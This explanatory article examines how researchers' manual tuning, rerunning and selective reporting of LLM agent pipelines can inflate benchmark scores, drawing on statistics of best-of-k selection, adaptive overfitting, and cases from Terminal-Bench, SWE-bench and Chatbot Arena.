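# Human adjustment of LLM agent pipelines between runs, and how it can inflate reported results

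## Pipelines, runs and the choices left to researchers

An agent pipeline is a large language model (LLM) together with the prompts, tools, code and rules that let it carry out a task in many steps, such as repairing a program or searching the web for an answer. Everything except the model is the scaffold, also called the harness. Researchers test a pipeline by running it on a set of tasks and counting how many it completes. Between runs, they often make changes, such as rewording a prompt, adding a tool or restarting an attempt that crashed. An adjustment is any change a person makes to the pipeline, its inputs or its outputs. Manual tuning is adjustment made in response to results in order to improve them.

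Tuning is an ordinary part of building an agent that works, but it can raise the agent's score without improving its ability on new tasks. This can happen because the developers had luck or because they fitted the pipeline to the particular test tasks. The scores matter because evaluations of LLMs drive decisions about deployment and safety standards, as Messing (2026) notes in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*.

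### One agent, tuned and rerun

*Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* (Trivedy, 2026) describes how LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, raised its coding agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 technical tasks in areas such as debugging, machine learning and biology. The agent solved 52.8% of the tasks with a default prompt and standard tools. The team recorded every action the agent took, used other agents to sort through the failures, made targeted changes to the scaffold and ran the tasks again. Trivedy writes that having a person review the proposed changes was helpful but not required.

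In the most common failure, the agent wrote a solution, reread its own code, judged that it looked fine and stopped. So the developers told the agent in its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before its task) to plan, build, test and fix, and they wrote code that intercepts the agent as it tries to finish and reminds it to check its work against the task. They also gave it a map of its working directories, warnings about the time left, and a suggestion to reconsider after many edits to the same file. They kept the same model, GPT-5.2-Codex, throughout. The score rose 13.7 points, or about twelve tasks, to 66.5%, and the agent moved from just outside the top 30 of the public leaderboard into the top five.

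The new pipeline solves more of these tasks than the old one did. That gain is real in the sense that evaluating an agent means evaluating the scaffold and the model together, as Anthropic's developer guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. It is harder to know whether the pipeline would solve more of other tasks. Testing one's own code is good practice nearly everywhere, but the time warnings are there because of the benchmark's strict timeouts, and Trivedy concedes that real coding usually has no such limits. The developers also told the agent that automated tests would measure its work and that it should follow file paths exactly, which suits the way the benchmark awards points. Trivedy gives no score on tasks outside the 89, so a reader cannot separate general improvement from fit to the benchmark.

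Engineers separate them by dividing the tasks. Development tasks are those whose results the developers study while they adjust the pipeline. Held-out tasks are test tasks whose content and scores played no part in building or adjusting it. The February project used the same 89 tasks for both purposes. Two months later, *Better Harness* (Trivedy, 2026) recommended splitting the tasks, arguing that test tasks act as training data for the scaffold and that repeated automatic improvement tends to overfit to the tasks it uses. In the new procedure, the team scores the unedited pipeline on both sets, looks for improvements using the development tasks and evaluates the final scaffold on the held-out tasks. If a developer edits the pipeline in response to a held-out score, those tasks become development tasks.

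Chance also affects scores. A run is one execution of the pipeline, from start to score, on a task or set of tasks. Two runs of an unchanged pipeline can end differently because the model's outputs vary, so Anthropic advises several attempts at each task. When a developer edits a prompt and the next run scores higher, the change in score combines the effect of the edit with chance variation.

### Researcher degrees of freedom

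Psychologists faced a version of this problem before LLMs existed. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) uses the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the decisions researchers make while collecting and analysing data, such as whether to gather more observations, which to exclude, which conditions to compare and which measures to combine. Researchers rarely make all these decisions beforehand, and they commonly explore the alternatives and report what "worked". For agent pipelines, the term covers choices in design, analysis and reporting that researchers can make after seeing results.

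To show how far this can go, the three psychologists used real participants and real statistics to support an impossible claim. They reported that students who listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" became almost a year and a half younger than students who heard another song, with a p-value of .040. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there is no real effect, and by convention researchers accept a finding when it is .05 or below. The first version of the report left out that the experiment had 34 participants rather than 20, that some had heard a third song, that the researchers had asked several other questions, and that they had checked the results after roughly every ten people without deciding in advance when to stop. The finding also depended on adjusting for the age of each participant's father, without which the p-value was .33.

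Simmons and colleagues then used simulation to measure the effect of such freedom. For each scenario, they drew 15,000 random samples from data with no effect, starting with 20 observations per group, and counted how often at least one of the available analyses was significant at the 5% level. A single test chosen in advance would be significant 5% of the time.

| What the simulated researcher may do | False positives |
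|---|---|
| Choose between two outcome measures or their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 observations per group if the first 20 show nothing | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender in one of two ways, or not at all | 11.7% |
| Keep three conditions or drop any one | 12.6% |
| Choose the measure and add observations | 14.4% |
| Choose the measure, add observations and adjust for gender | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

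A researcher who runs m independent tests at the 5% level has a 1 − 0.95^m chance of at least one false positive, or about 14% for three tests. Choosing between two measures or their average also means three tests, but the rate is only 9.5% because the measures are correlated and the tests partly repeat one another. Testing repeatedly during data collection inflates the false-positive rate more than many researchers suppose. Someone who starts with 10 observations per group and tests again after every new one, until the result is significant or each group has 50, finds a false effect 22% of the time. In a survey that the article cites, about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to deciding when to stop based on interim results.

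These percentages apply to small two-group experiments that end with a significance test, not to benchmark scores. The mechanism does carry over to agent pipelines, though. Rerunning an agent until the score looks right resembles adding observations until a result appears, and leaving out a group of tasks resembles dropping a condition.

### Forking paths

None of this requires dishonesty. Simmons and colleagues blame ambiguity about the best decision and the wish for a significant result. In some 30 articles, they found that psychologists used different rules to discard reaction times that were too fast to be genuine. Some dropped the fastest 2.5%, and others dropped everything under 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. Each rule is defensible, so a researcher can choose the one that helps produce a significant result and sincerely believe it is right.

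Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, take the argument a step further: the problem arises even for a researcher who carries out one analysis and never tries another. Write y for the data, T for a test and φ for all the choices that go into it, such as exclusions and control variables. They distinguish four procedures:

- T(y): there is only one possible test, and the researcher runs it.
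- T(y; φ): many tests are possible, and the researcher commits to one before seeing the data.
- T(y; φ(y)): the researcher runs a single test, but would have run a different one had the data come out differently.
- T(y; φ_best(y)): the researcher runs many tests and reports the best. This is "fishing".

Gelman and Loken think that much published work follows T(y; φ(y)), where the choice of test depends on the data, and that the researchers hear this criticism as a charge of fishing. They reply, truthfully, that they ran only one analysis. This doesn't answer the criticism, because a p-value describes how often a procedure would mislead across all the data that might have turned up, and the procedure includes the choices the researcher would have made with other data. Suppose a researcher expects Democrats and Republicans to perform differently on a mathematics test depending on whether its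 problems concern health care or the military. An effect only among men would fit the theory (men are more ideological), and so would an effect only among women (women are more sensitive to context). Each pattern would suggest a different reasonable analysis, and the researcher would run only one of them.

They grant that it may seem unfair to criticize researchers for what they would have done with different data, but reply that anyone who relies on p-values already accepts that kind of reasoning. They add that the many possible analysis paths would not matter much if real differences and samples were large and measurement error was small.

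The parallel with agents is close. A developer reads the records of the failed tasks, makes one sensible edit, reruns the pipeline once and reports the new score. Although she did not fish through many edits for the best score, different failures would have led her to a different edit, so her edit depends on the same tasks she then uses to score it. The rerun draws fresh outputs from the model, which removes some of the luck but not the edit's fit to those tasks. By Gelman and Loken's standard, LangChain's result is a mixed case because it is a large difference on a small sample.

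### What people can change in a pipeline

An agent pipeline offers more of these choices than most psychology experiments. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, gives the fullest list so far, with 31 degrees of freedom in seven categories, from the selection of the model to the final report. Vaccaro wrote the list for behavioural experiments, in which LLM agents play economic games or face moral dilemmas much as human participants would. Most of it also fits agent pipelines if the tempting result is taken to be a high score on a test of ability rather than a confirmed hypothesis. The table below adapts the list.

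| Choice | What a person may do after seeing results |
|---|---|
| Model version | Switch to another version or provider |
| Prompt | Reword or reorder instructions, swap the worked examples |
| Memory | Turn memory on or off, clear it between attempts |
| Tools | Add, remove or replace tools and the environment they run in |
| Token budget | Allow more text, turns or time, perhaps for one system only |
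| Retries | Repeat failed attempts, or change the rule for repeating them |
| Number of agents | Add agents, change their roles or who talks to whom |
| Task subset | Keep the tasks on which the system does well |
| Exclusions | Drop refusals, crashes or outlying runs |
| Grader | Change how answers are read or what counts as valid |
| Choice of output | Produce several outputs or runs and report the preferred one |

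Few of these choices have a natural default. No principle determines the right number of retries, and a token budget (the amount of text a model may read and write) can change both the agent's strategy and how often it succeeds. The choices also multiply, so twelve wordings of a prompt, three models, four temperature settings (temperature controls how random the model's outputs are) and three retry rules make 432 possible pipelines, without any change to the grader. Vaccaro's simulation of a single psychological question covered 2,430 defensible configurations, and the results ranged from a strong effect to a reversed one.

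Researchers will find it hard to predict which choice matters most. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, cites swings of up to 76 points from prompt formatting alone. When Messing broke down the variance in a safety benchmark, prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5% of it and the choice of judge models for 43.8%. These findings don't contradict each other, because they concern different models and tasks. But they mean that a researcher who reports the prompt carefully and says little about the grader may leave out the choice that most affected the results.

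### Why the search is cheap and hard to see

Vaccaro argues that the danger depends on both the time and money needed to try one more configuration and the number of configurations a researcher could defend. Experiments on people allow many choices, but recruitment, payment and ethical review make each new attempt slow and expensive. Conventional machine-learning benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but fixed test sets and standard metrics leave fewer choices. Experiments with agents also allow many choices, but trying another configuration takes seconds and costs pennies, so searching through many becomes routine.

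The search also leaves little record. A paper may report one model but not mention two others that the researchers tried, or print a prompt without the dozens of drafts that came before it.

Researchers disagree about whether plans made in advance are still needed when experiments are cheap to rerun. The economist John Horton and his co-authors doubted in 2023 that committing to a plan has much point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Others hold that open code is enough, since anyone can run the experiment again. Vaccaro replies that expense used to limit the search, and that with the expense gone something else has to. Open code lets outsiders repeat the final configuration but doesn't show them the ones the researchers abandoned. *Autonomous Research Agents* provides some evidence for this last point. Of the systems in the survey, 83% came with code and 71% with prompts,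 yet outsiders could rarely audit how the prompts had evolved.

Agent benchmarks such as Terminal-Bench supply the tasks and the grader but leave the scaffold to researchers. The cost argument needs a correction here, because full runs are often expensive. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) puts the price of running a large agent benchmark, such as the 2,294 tasks of SWE-bench, at thousands of dollars per model. At that price, a team will not try 432 pipelines on the full set. It can still try them on a handful of tasks, but it then also has to choose which tasks to run.

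### Adjustments that can raise a reported score

The clearest case is tuning on the test data. Textbooks forbid this for hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that govern how a model trains. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, name well-known systems whose developers did it anyway, often because the official test answers were not public. For example, the developers of the language model RoBERTa kept the saved version with the highest validation accuracy and reported accuracy on that same data. In their own experiments, Fregonara and colleagues found that this kind of tuning did inflate results, but often only slightly. This is somewhat reassuring, but they picked the best of 30 random settings. A developer who reads the failures and edits the pipeline to fix them could fit the test more closely.

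Choosing the scaffold or the inference settings (which govern the model while it works) after seeing scores is the same practice applied to another part of the pipeline. LangChain's agent scored 53.9% with the model's reasoning effort at its maximum throughout, because it ran out of time, and 63.6% with effort one level lower. The developers settled on maximum effort for planning and checking and less for the building in between, which scored 66.5%. The gap between the worst and best of these settings, 12.6 points, is nearly as large as the total improvement the company reported.

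Seed picking means trying several seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices, and reporting the one that did best. Any gain comes from luck alone. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2025) uses the term "seed hacking" for choosing seeds that make a new method look better when the method itself improves nothing. The gain can be modest for conventional models. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) found that picking the best of ten seeds raised scores by 0.016 on average, on an accuracy scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. Many commercial LLMs don't let users set a seed, but researchers can do the equivalent by running the agent again and keeping the better attempt.

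Developers also patch particular failures. At LangChain, an agent failed two tasks about recurring reports and calendar briefings because it asked for a schedule it already had. The fix was an instruction not to ask for details the user had supplied, which would help any assistant. Other patches help only with the task that prompted them, and Trivedy reports that human reviewers often find such narrow instructions in the output of the automatic procedure.

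A comparison can mislead even when the winning score is sound, if developers did less to improve the other model's results. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 59.6% in an earlier version of LangChain's scaffold, and Trivedy says it trailed because the team had not put it through the same rounds of improvement. Without that explanation, readers would take the seven-point gap for a difference between models. Fregonara and colleagues found that rankings barely changed when every model had been tuned on the test set, but they call it unfair to compare a model tuned that way with one that was not.

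Moghadasi and Ghaderi add two practices in which results are described inaccurately or incompletely. In "silent subsetting", researchers run part of a benchmark and report it as the whole. In "harness drift", two teams report results on the same benchmark using different scaffolds, and neither specifies which scaffold it used. Moghadasi and Ghaderi began their audit after finding two scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks. The two reports had used different scaffolds, one of which had changed in the meantime, and after an afternoon of reading they still could not tell which score to cite.

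How common these practices are is unknown. Fregonara and colleagues collected examples where they found them, a single auditor scored the twelve papers in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's pilot, and the work on seed hacking simulates the practice without claiming that anyone has done it. These studies show that researchers can adjust pipelines in these ways, and in several cases that they have, but none gives a rate.

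## How picking among runs raises a score

A higher score after an adjustment can come from luck in the chosen run, from fit to the particular test tasks, or from real improvement that carries over to new tasks. Only real improvement supports a general claim about the pipeline.

Further measurements can separate the three. Let R be the reported score, T the average that the same pipeline would reach over many runs on the same tasks, and N its average on new tasks of the same kind. If the original pipeline averages N₀ on new tasks, then

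R − N₀ = (R − T) + (T − N) + (N − N₀)

Here R − T is luck, T − N is fit to the test tasks, and N − N₀ is real improvement. Suppose a team starts with a pipeline that averages 50% on new tasks and, after some tuning, reports 58%. Reruns of the tuned pipeline average 55%, and on new tasks it averages 52%. Luck and fit then account for three points each, and the pipeline has improved by two. (T − N does not come from tuning alone, because a test set can happen to be easier than the tasks it stands for.)

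### The best of several equal runs

Luck is the easiest part to calculate. Suppose a team has k variants of a pipeline that are all equally good, for example k wordings of a prompt that make no difference to the agent. Each has a true success rate μ, and a single run returns μ plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation s. The team runs each variant once and reports the highest score. On average, that score is μ + s·m_k, where m_k is the mean of the largest of k draws from a standard normal distribution:

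m_k = k ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)^(k−1) dz

In this integral, φ(z) is the density of one draw at z, Φ(z)^(k−1) is the probability that the other k − 1 draws all fall below z, and the factor k accounts for the fact that any of the k draws may be the largest.

| Runs (k) | m_k | Average inflation if s is 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.7 |
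| 50 | 2.25 | 4.5 |

The inflation grows slowly with the number of runs. The first five runs add more than the next 45, so a team can get most of the increase from a small search.

If a team runs ten variants that each have a true success rate of 50%, with noise of 2 points (one standard deviation) per run, and reports the best score, it will report 53.1% on average. If someone else runs the winning variant again, the average result is 50%. A reader who sees the score fall by three points may well look for a bug, even though nothing broke between the two runs. The best of ten runs also varies less than a single run, with a standard deviation of only about 1.2 points, so a team that repeated the whole exercise would probably land near 53% again and take that as confirmation.

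Now suppose the team compares its result with a baseline pipeline that is equally good but run only once. The new pipeline will lead by 3.1 points on average, due entirely to luck. It will score higher ten times in eleven, because each of the eleven equivalent runs is equally likely to be the highest and ten of them belong to the team. Even a baseline with a true rate of 52% would score about a point lower on average. Giving both pipelines ten runs and reporting the best of each removes the bias from the comparison if their noise is similar, but both scores would still be too high.

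Variants usually differ somewhat in quality, so the one with the best score tends to be better than average. If the true success rates vary with standard deviation t, the best score exceeds the average by m_k√(s² + t²), but only a fraction t²/(s² + t²) of that gain is real. With ten variants averaging 50%, s of 2 points and t of 1 point, the team reports 53.4% on average for a variant whose true rate is about 50.7%, so four-fifths of the apparent gain is luck.

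### Stopping at a good score

A developer can inflate a score about as much without choosing among ten runs. Suppose she reruns the 50% pipeline until it scores at least 52%, then reports that score, which she can truthfully describe as her most recent run. Each run has a 16% chance of scoring that high, so she needs about six runs on average. The scores that reach 52% average 53.05%, so she reports almost the same figure as the team that picked the best of ten.

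This kind of optional stopping is worse in one respect than the version Simmons and colleagues simulated. A psychologist who keeps adding participants also keeps the earlier data in the analysis, so a lucky streak has to outweigh that data. The developer discards her earlier runs, so she needs only one lucky run, and with no limit on attempts she will eventually get one.

### How noisy agent runs are

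All of this depends on the size of s. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured s on the 500 software-repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They paired each of three models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2) with each of two scaffolds, their own minimal nano-agent and the fuller R2E-Gym. They ran each pair at the recommended temperature and again at temperature zero, where a model should in theory always choose its most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). Ten runs of each of the twelve configurations produced 60,000 trajectories, the complete records of individual attempts.

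The standard deviation between runs of the same configuration ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. The gap between the best and worst of ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym averaged 23.9%, but a researcher who ran it once could have reported anything from 21.4% to 26.4%. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation, because rounding errors and the way servers batch requests still cause small differences in the model's calculations. Devstral-2 had the widest gap, from 60.6% to 66.6%, at temperature zero.

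Small differences between runs grow because an agent builds each step on the ones before. In one task, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one planned to "search for" a piece of code and the other planned to "check" the source. The first agent searched a single file and later put its patch in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs usually diverged within the first 1% of the trajectory, and they expect longer tasks to be even noisier.

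Their data also provide a check on the best-of-k formula. In eleven of the twelve configurations, the scores were compatible with a normal distribution, although ten runs are too few for a demanding test. With DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, the best of ten runs was 2.6 points above the average, compared with 2.3 from the formula. With the same model in nano-agent, the one configuration that failed the normality test, the best run was 1.0 point above the average, compared with 1.5 from the formula. So on this benchmark, picking the best of ten runs typically adds about two points. Many papers claim improvements of that size from a single run. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that researchers need about nine runs of each agent to detect a true difference of 2 points reliably (with 80% power at the 5% level), and 36 runs of each to detect a difference of 1 point.

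Smaller benchmarks are noisier. If the outcomes of different tasks are independent, the standard deviation of a run on n tasks can't exceed 50/√n points, which is 2.2 points for 500 tasks and 5.3 for the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Real agents vary less than this because they nearly always solve some tasks and nearly always fail others. Scaling the median standard deviation of 1.5 points to 89 tasks gives roughly 3.6 points, and the best of ten runs would then score about 5.5 points above the average. This is only a rough guide, since it applies one benchmark's noise to another. It suggests that luck alone is unlikely to explain LangChain's gain of 13.7 points, but could account for several of the smaller steps along the way.

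The same problem affects plain question answering. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, tried different prompts and temperatures with one model on GPQA-Diamond, a test of 198 science questions. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant. A team that had tuned its prompt on those questions could have reported 80% and credited its prompt for the higher score.

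### Picking task by task

Choosing the best attempt at each task separately raises the score far more than choosing the best whole run. Two measures show the range of possible scores, and Bjarnason and colleagues recommend reporting them together. Pass@k, the optimistic measure, is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts. Pass^k, the pessimistic measure, is the share it solves in all k attempts. With a single attempt, the two are the same.

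| Agent | Solved in all five attempts | Solved in one attempt, on average | Solved at least once in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 15.5% | 34.4% | 52.9% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 49.1% | 63.5% | 76.2% |

The optimistic and pessimistic figures for DeepSWE-preview differ by 37.4 points. Across all twelve configurations, going from one attempt to five raised the score by at most 24.9 points.

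Picking the best of five complete runs of DeepSWE-preview would add about 1.7 points to the average score, while picking the best of five attempts at each task adds 18.5. The difference arises because most of the good and bad luck cancels across the 500 tasks in a complete run, whereas picking task by task keeps only the good luck. Restarting failed attempts is a very ordinary adjustment, but a researcher who restarts each failure up to four times and counts a task as solved once any attempt succeeds is measuring pass@5. That figure is fine if the paper labels it as pass@5, and it may even be the relevant one for a user whose own tests can recognise a correct solution. But if the paper presents it as the success rate of a single attempt, it overstates the agent's ability by more than half.

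### What each score reveals about the test

Rerunning a pipeline on the same test tasks can show that a high score was partly luck, but not that the pipeline has been fitted to those tasks. Each time a developer uses a test score to decide what to try next, that decision builds some information about the test into the next version of the pipeline. Computer scientists call the resulting fit to the test adaptive overfitting.

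Picking among runs inflates a score only mildly if a team fixes its variants before looking at any scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), a paper on leaderboards for machine-learning competitions, starts from a standard result. For k classifiers chosen without reference to the n test examples, the probability that any of the k scores is off by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). The exponential term bounds the chance of a large error for one classifier (Hoeffding's inequality), and the factor k adds up the chances for all of them. On 500 tasks, a single score is within 6.1 points of the truth with 95% confidence. The margin is 7.7 points for ten variants and 10.3 for a thousand. Trying many variants adds little error because the margin grows only with the square root of log k.

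The guarantee fails when later choices depend on earlier scores. Blum and Hardt demonstrate this with an attack that requires no skill at the task. A contestant submits random guesses to a leaderboard that scores them against n hidden yes-or-no answers, where n is 4,000. Each submission scores close to 50%. She keeps those that score at least 50% and takes their majority vote on each question. Each submission she kept agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, by an amount on the order of 1/√n, and the vote combines these small advantages. After k submissions, the combined guess beats chance by an amount on the order of √(k/n). With 400 submissions, it scores about 57%, whereas the best single submission would score just over 52%. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the final submission still scored about 50% on 8,000 further answers that the leaderboard did not use, because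 the contestant had learned nothing about the questions.

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) describes the same contrast in terms of how much data is needed to get an accurate answer.

| | Choices fixed in advance | Choices that depend on earlier scores |
|---|---|---|
| Possible error with k choices and n tasks | about √(log k / n) | about √(k / n) |
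| Tasks needed to keep the error below τ | about log k / τ² | about k / τ² |
| Growth in tasks needed when k rises from 10 to 1,000 | 3 times | 100 times |

The right-hand column applies to ordinary average scores released without any protection. Dwork and colleagues also devised safeguards, including a reusable holdout set that reveals less information per answer. They point out that a single round of adaptation can be enough to inflate a score. Blum and Hardt's attack also needs only one round, because the contestant can prepare all her random guesses beforehand and only the final vote depends on the scores.

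Ordinary development can leak information from a benchmark in the same way as a deliberate attack. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) lists tuning settings, checking a stopping condition and "analyst-in-the-loop decisions" among the common causes. The last of these describes quite well a developer who edits a prompt between runs. The paper also shows how to measure the leak in bits. If everything an analyst has learned from the test fits into b bits, it can lead her to at most 2^b different next steps, and any statistical guarantee about the result has to cover all of them.

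The count is high for agent developers because they see much more than a score. A score on 500 tasks can take 501 values, or about nine bits. A list of which tasks passed and failed can hold 500 bits, and the transcripts of the attempts hold far more. If the 95% guarantee has to cover every possible next step, the margin of error is 26 points after ten scores and 59 points after one complete list of passes and failures, which is too wide to be useful.

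These are worst cases, for an analyst who exploits every bit. The margin is smaller when the developer might have ended up with fewer different pipelines. If she would only have chosen among 50 general instructions, such as a reminder to test the code before finishing, then the bound for 50 fixed variants applies however closely she studied the failures, and the margin is 8.7 points rather than 6.1. That bound does not cover a long patch written for one failed task, because there are as many possible patches as there are ways to fail. Epoch AI's warning that customising the scaffold for each model "risks hill-climbing on the evaluation" fits this distinction, since every customisation enlarges the set of pipelines that the developer might have reached.

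### Replications on ImageNet and Kaggle

Researchers who looked for overfitting in conventional machine learning found surprisingly little, though theory allows it to be severe. By 2019, developers had been comparing image classifiers on the same two test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for almost ten years, and had routinely tuned their models on them. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could, with 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They then tested old and new models on both the original and new test sets.

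Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts: an adaptivity gap (overfitting to the old test images), a distribution gap (the new images may be harder) and ordinary sampling error, which was too small to matter with test sets of this size. Distinguishing the first two requires comparing a long series of models. If adaptation to the old images were the cause, the later models, which came after years of tuning by many groups, should have lost the most. But the ranking hardly changed, and the best models tended to lose less. Each additional point on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and about 1.1 for ImageNet. Recht and colleagues also got almost exactly the original ImageNet scores when they kept only the easiest of their candidate images. They concluded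 that the new images were slightly harder and that the progress had been real.

Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, provides a cleaner experiment. It divides the test data in two, usually at random, shows contestants their scores on the public part and decides the winner on the private part. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 of these competitions and found little sign of adaptive overfitting, the kind caused by reusing test data, although Dwork and colleagues had cited the competitions in 2014 as clear evidence of it. Even among the leading entries, in competitions with up to 35,000 submissions, it typically accounted for less than one percentage point of accuracy. The exceptions mostly had tiny test sets, including one with 90 public examples and two with 100 and 209 private ones, or data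 that the organisers had not split at random. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting.

Blum and Hardt had already offered an explanation. Contestants who only check whether their latest submission clearly beats their previous best learn very little from each result, because clear improvements are rare and become rarer as the best score rises. These contestants use the leaderboard to check their progress, whereas the random-guess attack depends on using it as a source of data.

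Much of this reassurance does not carry over to small agent benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks and Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89, which is closer to the size of the competitions that Roelofs and colleagues set aside as outliers than to the 10,000 examples they suggest. Kaggle's contestants saw one number per submission, while agent developers read transcripts of individual failures. Contestants also had separate training data to learn from and used the leaderboard mainly to choose among the results, whereas LangChain's developers had no such second set. Other differences lower the risk of overfitting, since an agent team makes dozens of edits rather than thousands of submissions, and many of its edits are general advice that could hardly encode the answers to particular tasks. The older studies therefore show that heavy reuse of a test set need not cause much overfitting, but not that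 it is harmless with 89 tasks and a developer who has read every failure.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of picking among model variants comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method similar to chess ratings, converts the votes into scores, and a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of direct comparisons. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies were testing several unreleased variants at once and publishing only the score of the one they preferred. The researchers asked anonymous models who had made them, and identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4 and ten from Google. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes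 on the leaderboard.

Singh and colleagues' central argument, the best-of-k argument, is that the highest of several noisy estimates is biased upwards, whereas the Bradley–Terry model assumes that each score is an unbiased estimate of a model's strength. To see the effect in practice, they submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1059 and 1097 with nine models in between.

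They also simulated larger numbers of variants, but the paper reports the gains inconsistently. The main text gives a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, while a summary gives about 100 points from ten. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the leaderboard's operators, objects that the result depends entirely on how much variation the simulation assumes. The best-of-k formula supports the objection. Gaining 50 points from 20 variants requires scores with a standard deviation of about 27 points, and gaining 100 from ten requires about 65.

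Arena, the organisation that runs the leaderboard, puts the effect of luck at around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which is about what the formula gives for 50 equally good variants if the noise in each score is 5 points. Arena says the bias shrinks towards zero as new visitors vote on the released model. It also denies favouritism, saying that every provider may test as many variants as capacity allows and that its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024. It says the difference between the two identical copies is ordinary noise because their confidence intervals overlap. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism that a provider with two noisy scores can publish the higher one.

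The two sides disagree most about variants that really differ. The technical note describes choosing a truly better variant as a benefit, since "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job". Singh and colleagues reply in effect that the ranking then compares one company's best of 27 with another's only attempt. In their simulation, such selection lets a weaker family of models overtake a stronger one. Both points are sound because they answer different questions. Once enough new votes have come in, selection among variants does no harm to a reader who wants to know which released model Arena's visitors prefer, but it can still mislead one who wants to know which company builds better models in general.

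A variant can also score well because it suits the tastes of Arena's visitors, and new votes from the same public cannot correct for that. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Meta acknowledged that it had entered a version of Llama 4 optimised for the leaderboard, and the ordinary version, Maverick, did much worse there. To test the effect directly, Singh and colleagues trained a model three times, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples coming from Arena conversations. They compared each version with a model of similar size on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts drawn from Arena, and the share of wins rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. The gain did not carry over to MMLU, a general knowledge test, where the scores were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

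Arena objects that the size of the gain is weak evidence about the live leaderboard, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of prompts judged by a language model, with no human votes. The experiment also involved training, which can fit a model to far more detail than a prompt edit can. The improvement may also have carried over to new prompts of the kind Arena's visitors write, and some developers would count that as a real gain. How much of a gain counts as fit to the benchmark therefore depends on how widely the developer means the claim to apply. Some of the gain may have come from fitting to specific prompts, since 7.3% of the prompts that Cohere received from Arena in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

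In response to the criticism, Arena said it would mark a new model's score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in, if the provider had tested more than ten variants in parallel. Fixed agent benchmarks don't keep collecting new evidence in this way, so a lucky score stands until someone runs the pipeline again.

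## Telling oversight from manual tuning

Some of what people do around an agent has no bearing on its score, and some of it decides the score. A researcher who renews an agent's expired password helps it far less than one who tells it which file contains the bug, though both could truthfully report that a person stepped in. People get involved in roughly four ways:

- Oversight is watching, approving or stopping a system without supplying it with solutions.
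- Operation is the work that keeps a system running, such as restarting it, granting permissions, or giving it access to accounts and files.
- Manual tuning, as defined earlier, is adjustment in response to results.
- Selection is choosing which outputs, attempts or runs to keep or report.

Selecting the best run tends to raise a reported score through luck, while manual tuning tends to raise it by fitting the pipeline to the test tasks, by really improving the pipeline, or both. Oversight and operation should ideally add nothing to the score, but they can become selection or tuning. A person who approves an agent's plans is overseeing it. If she keeps rejecting plans until she sees one that she knows will work, she is also selecting.

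### What "human in the loop" leaves open

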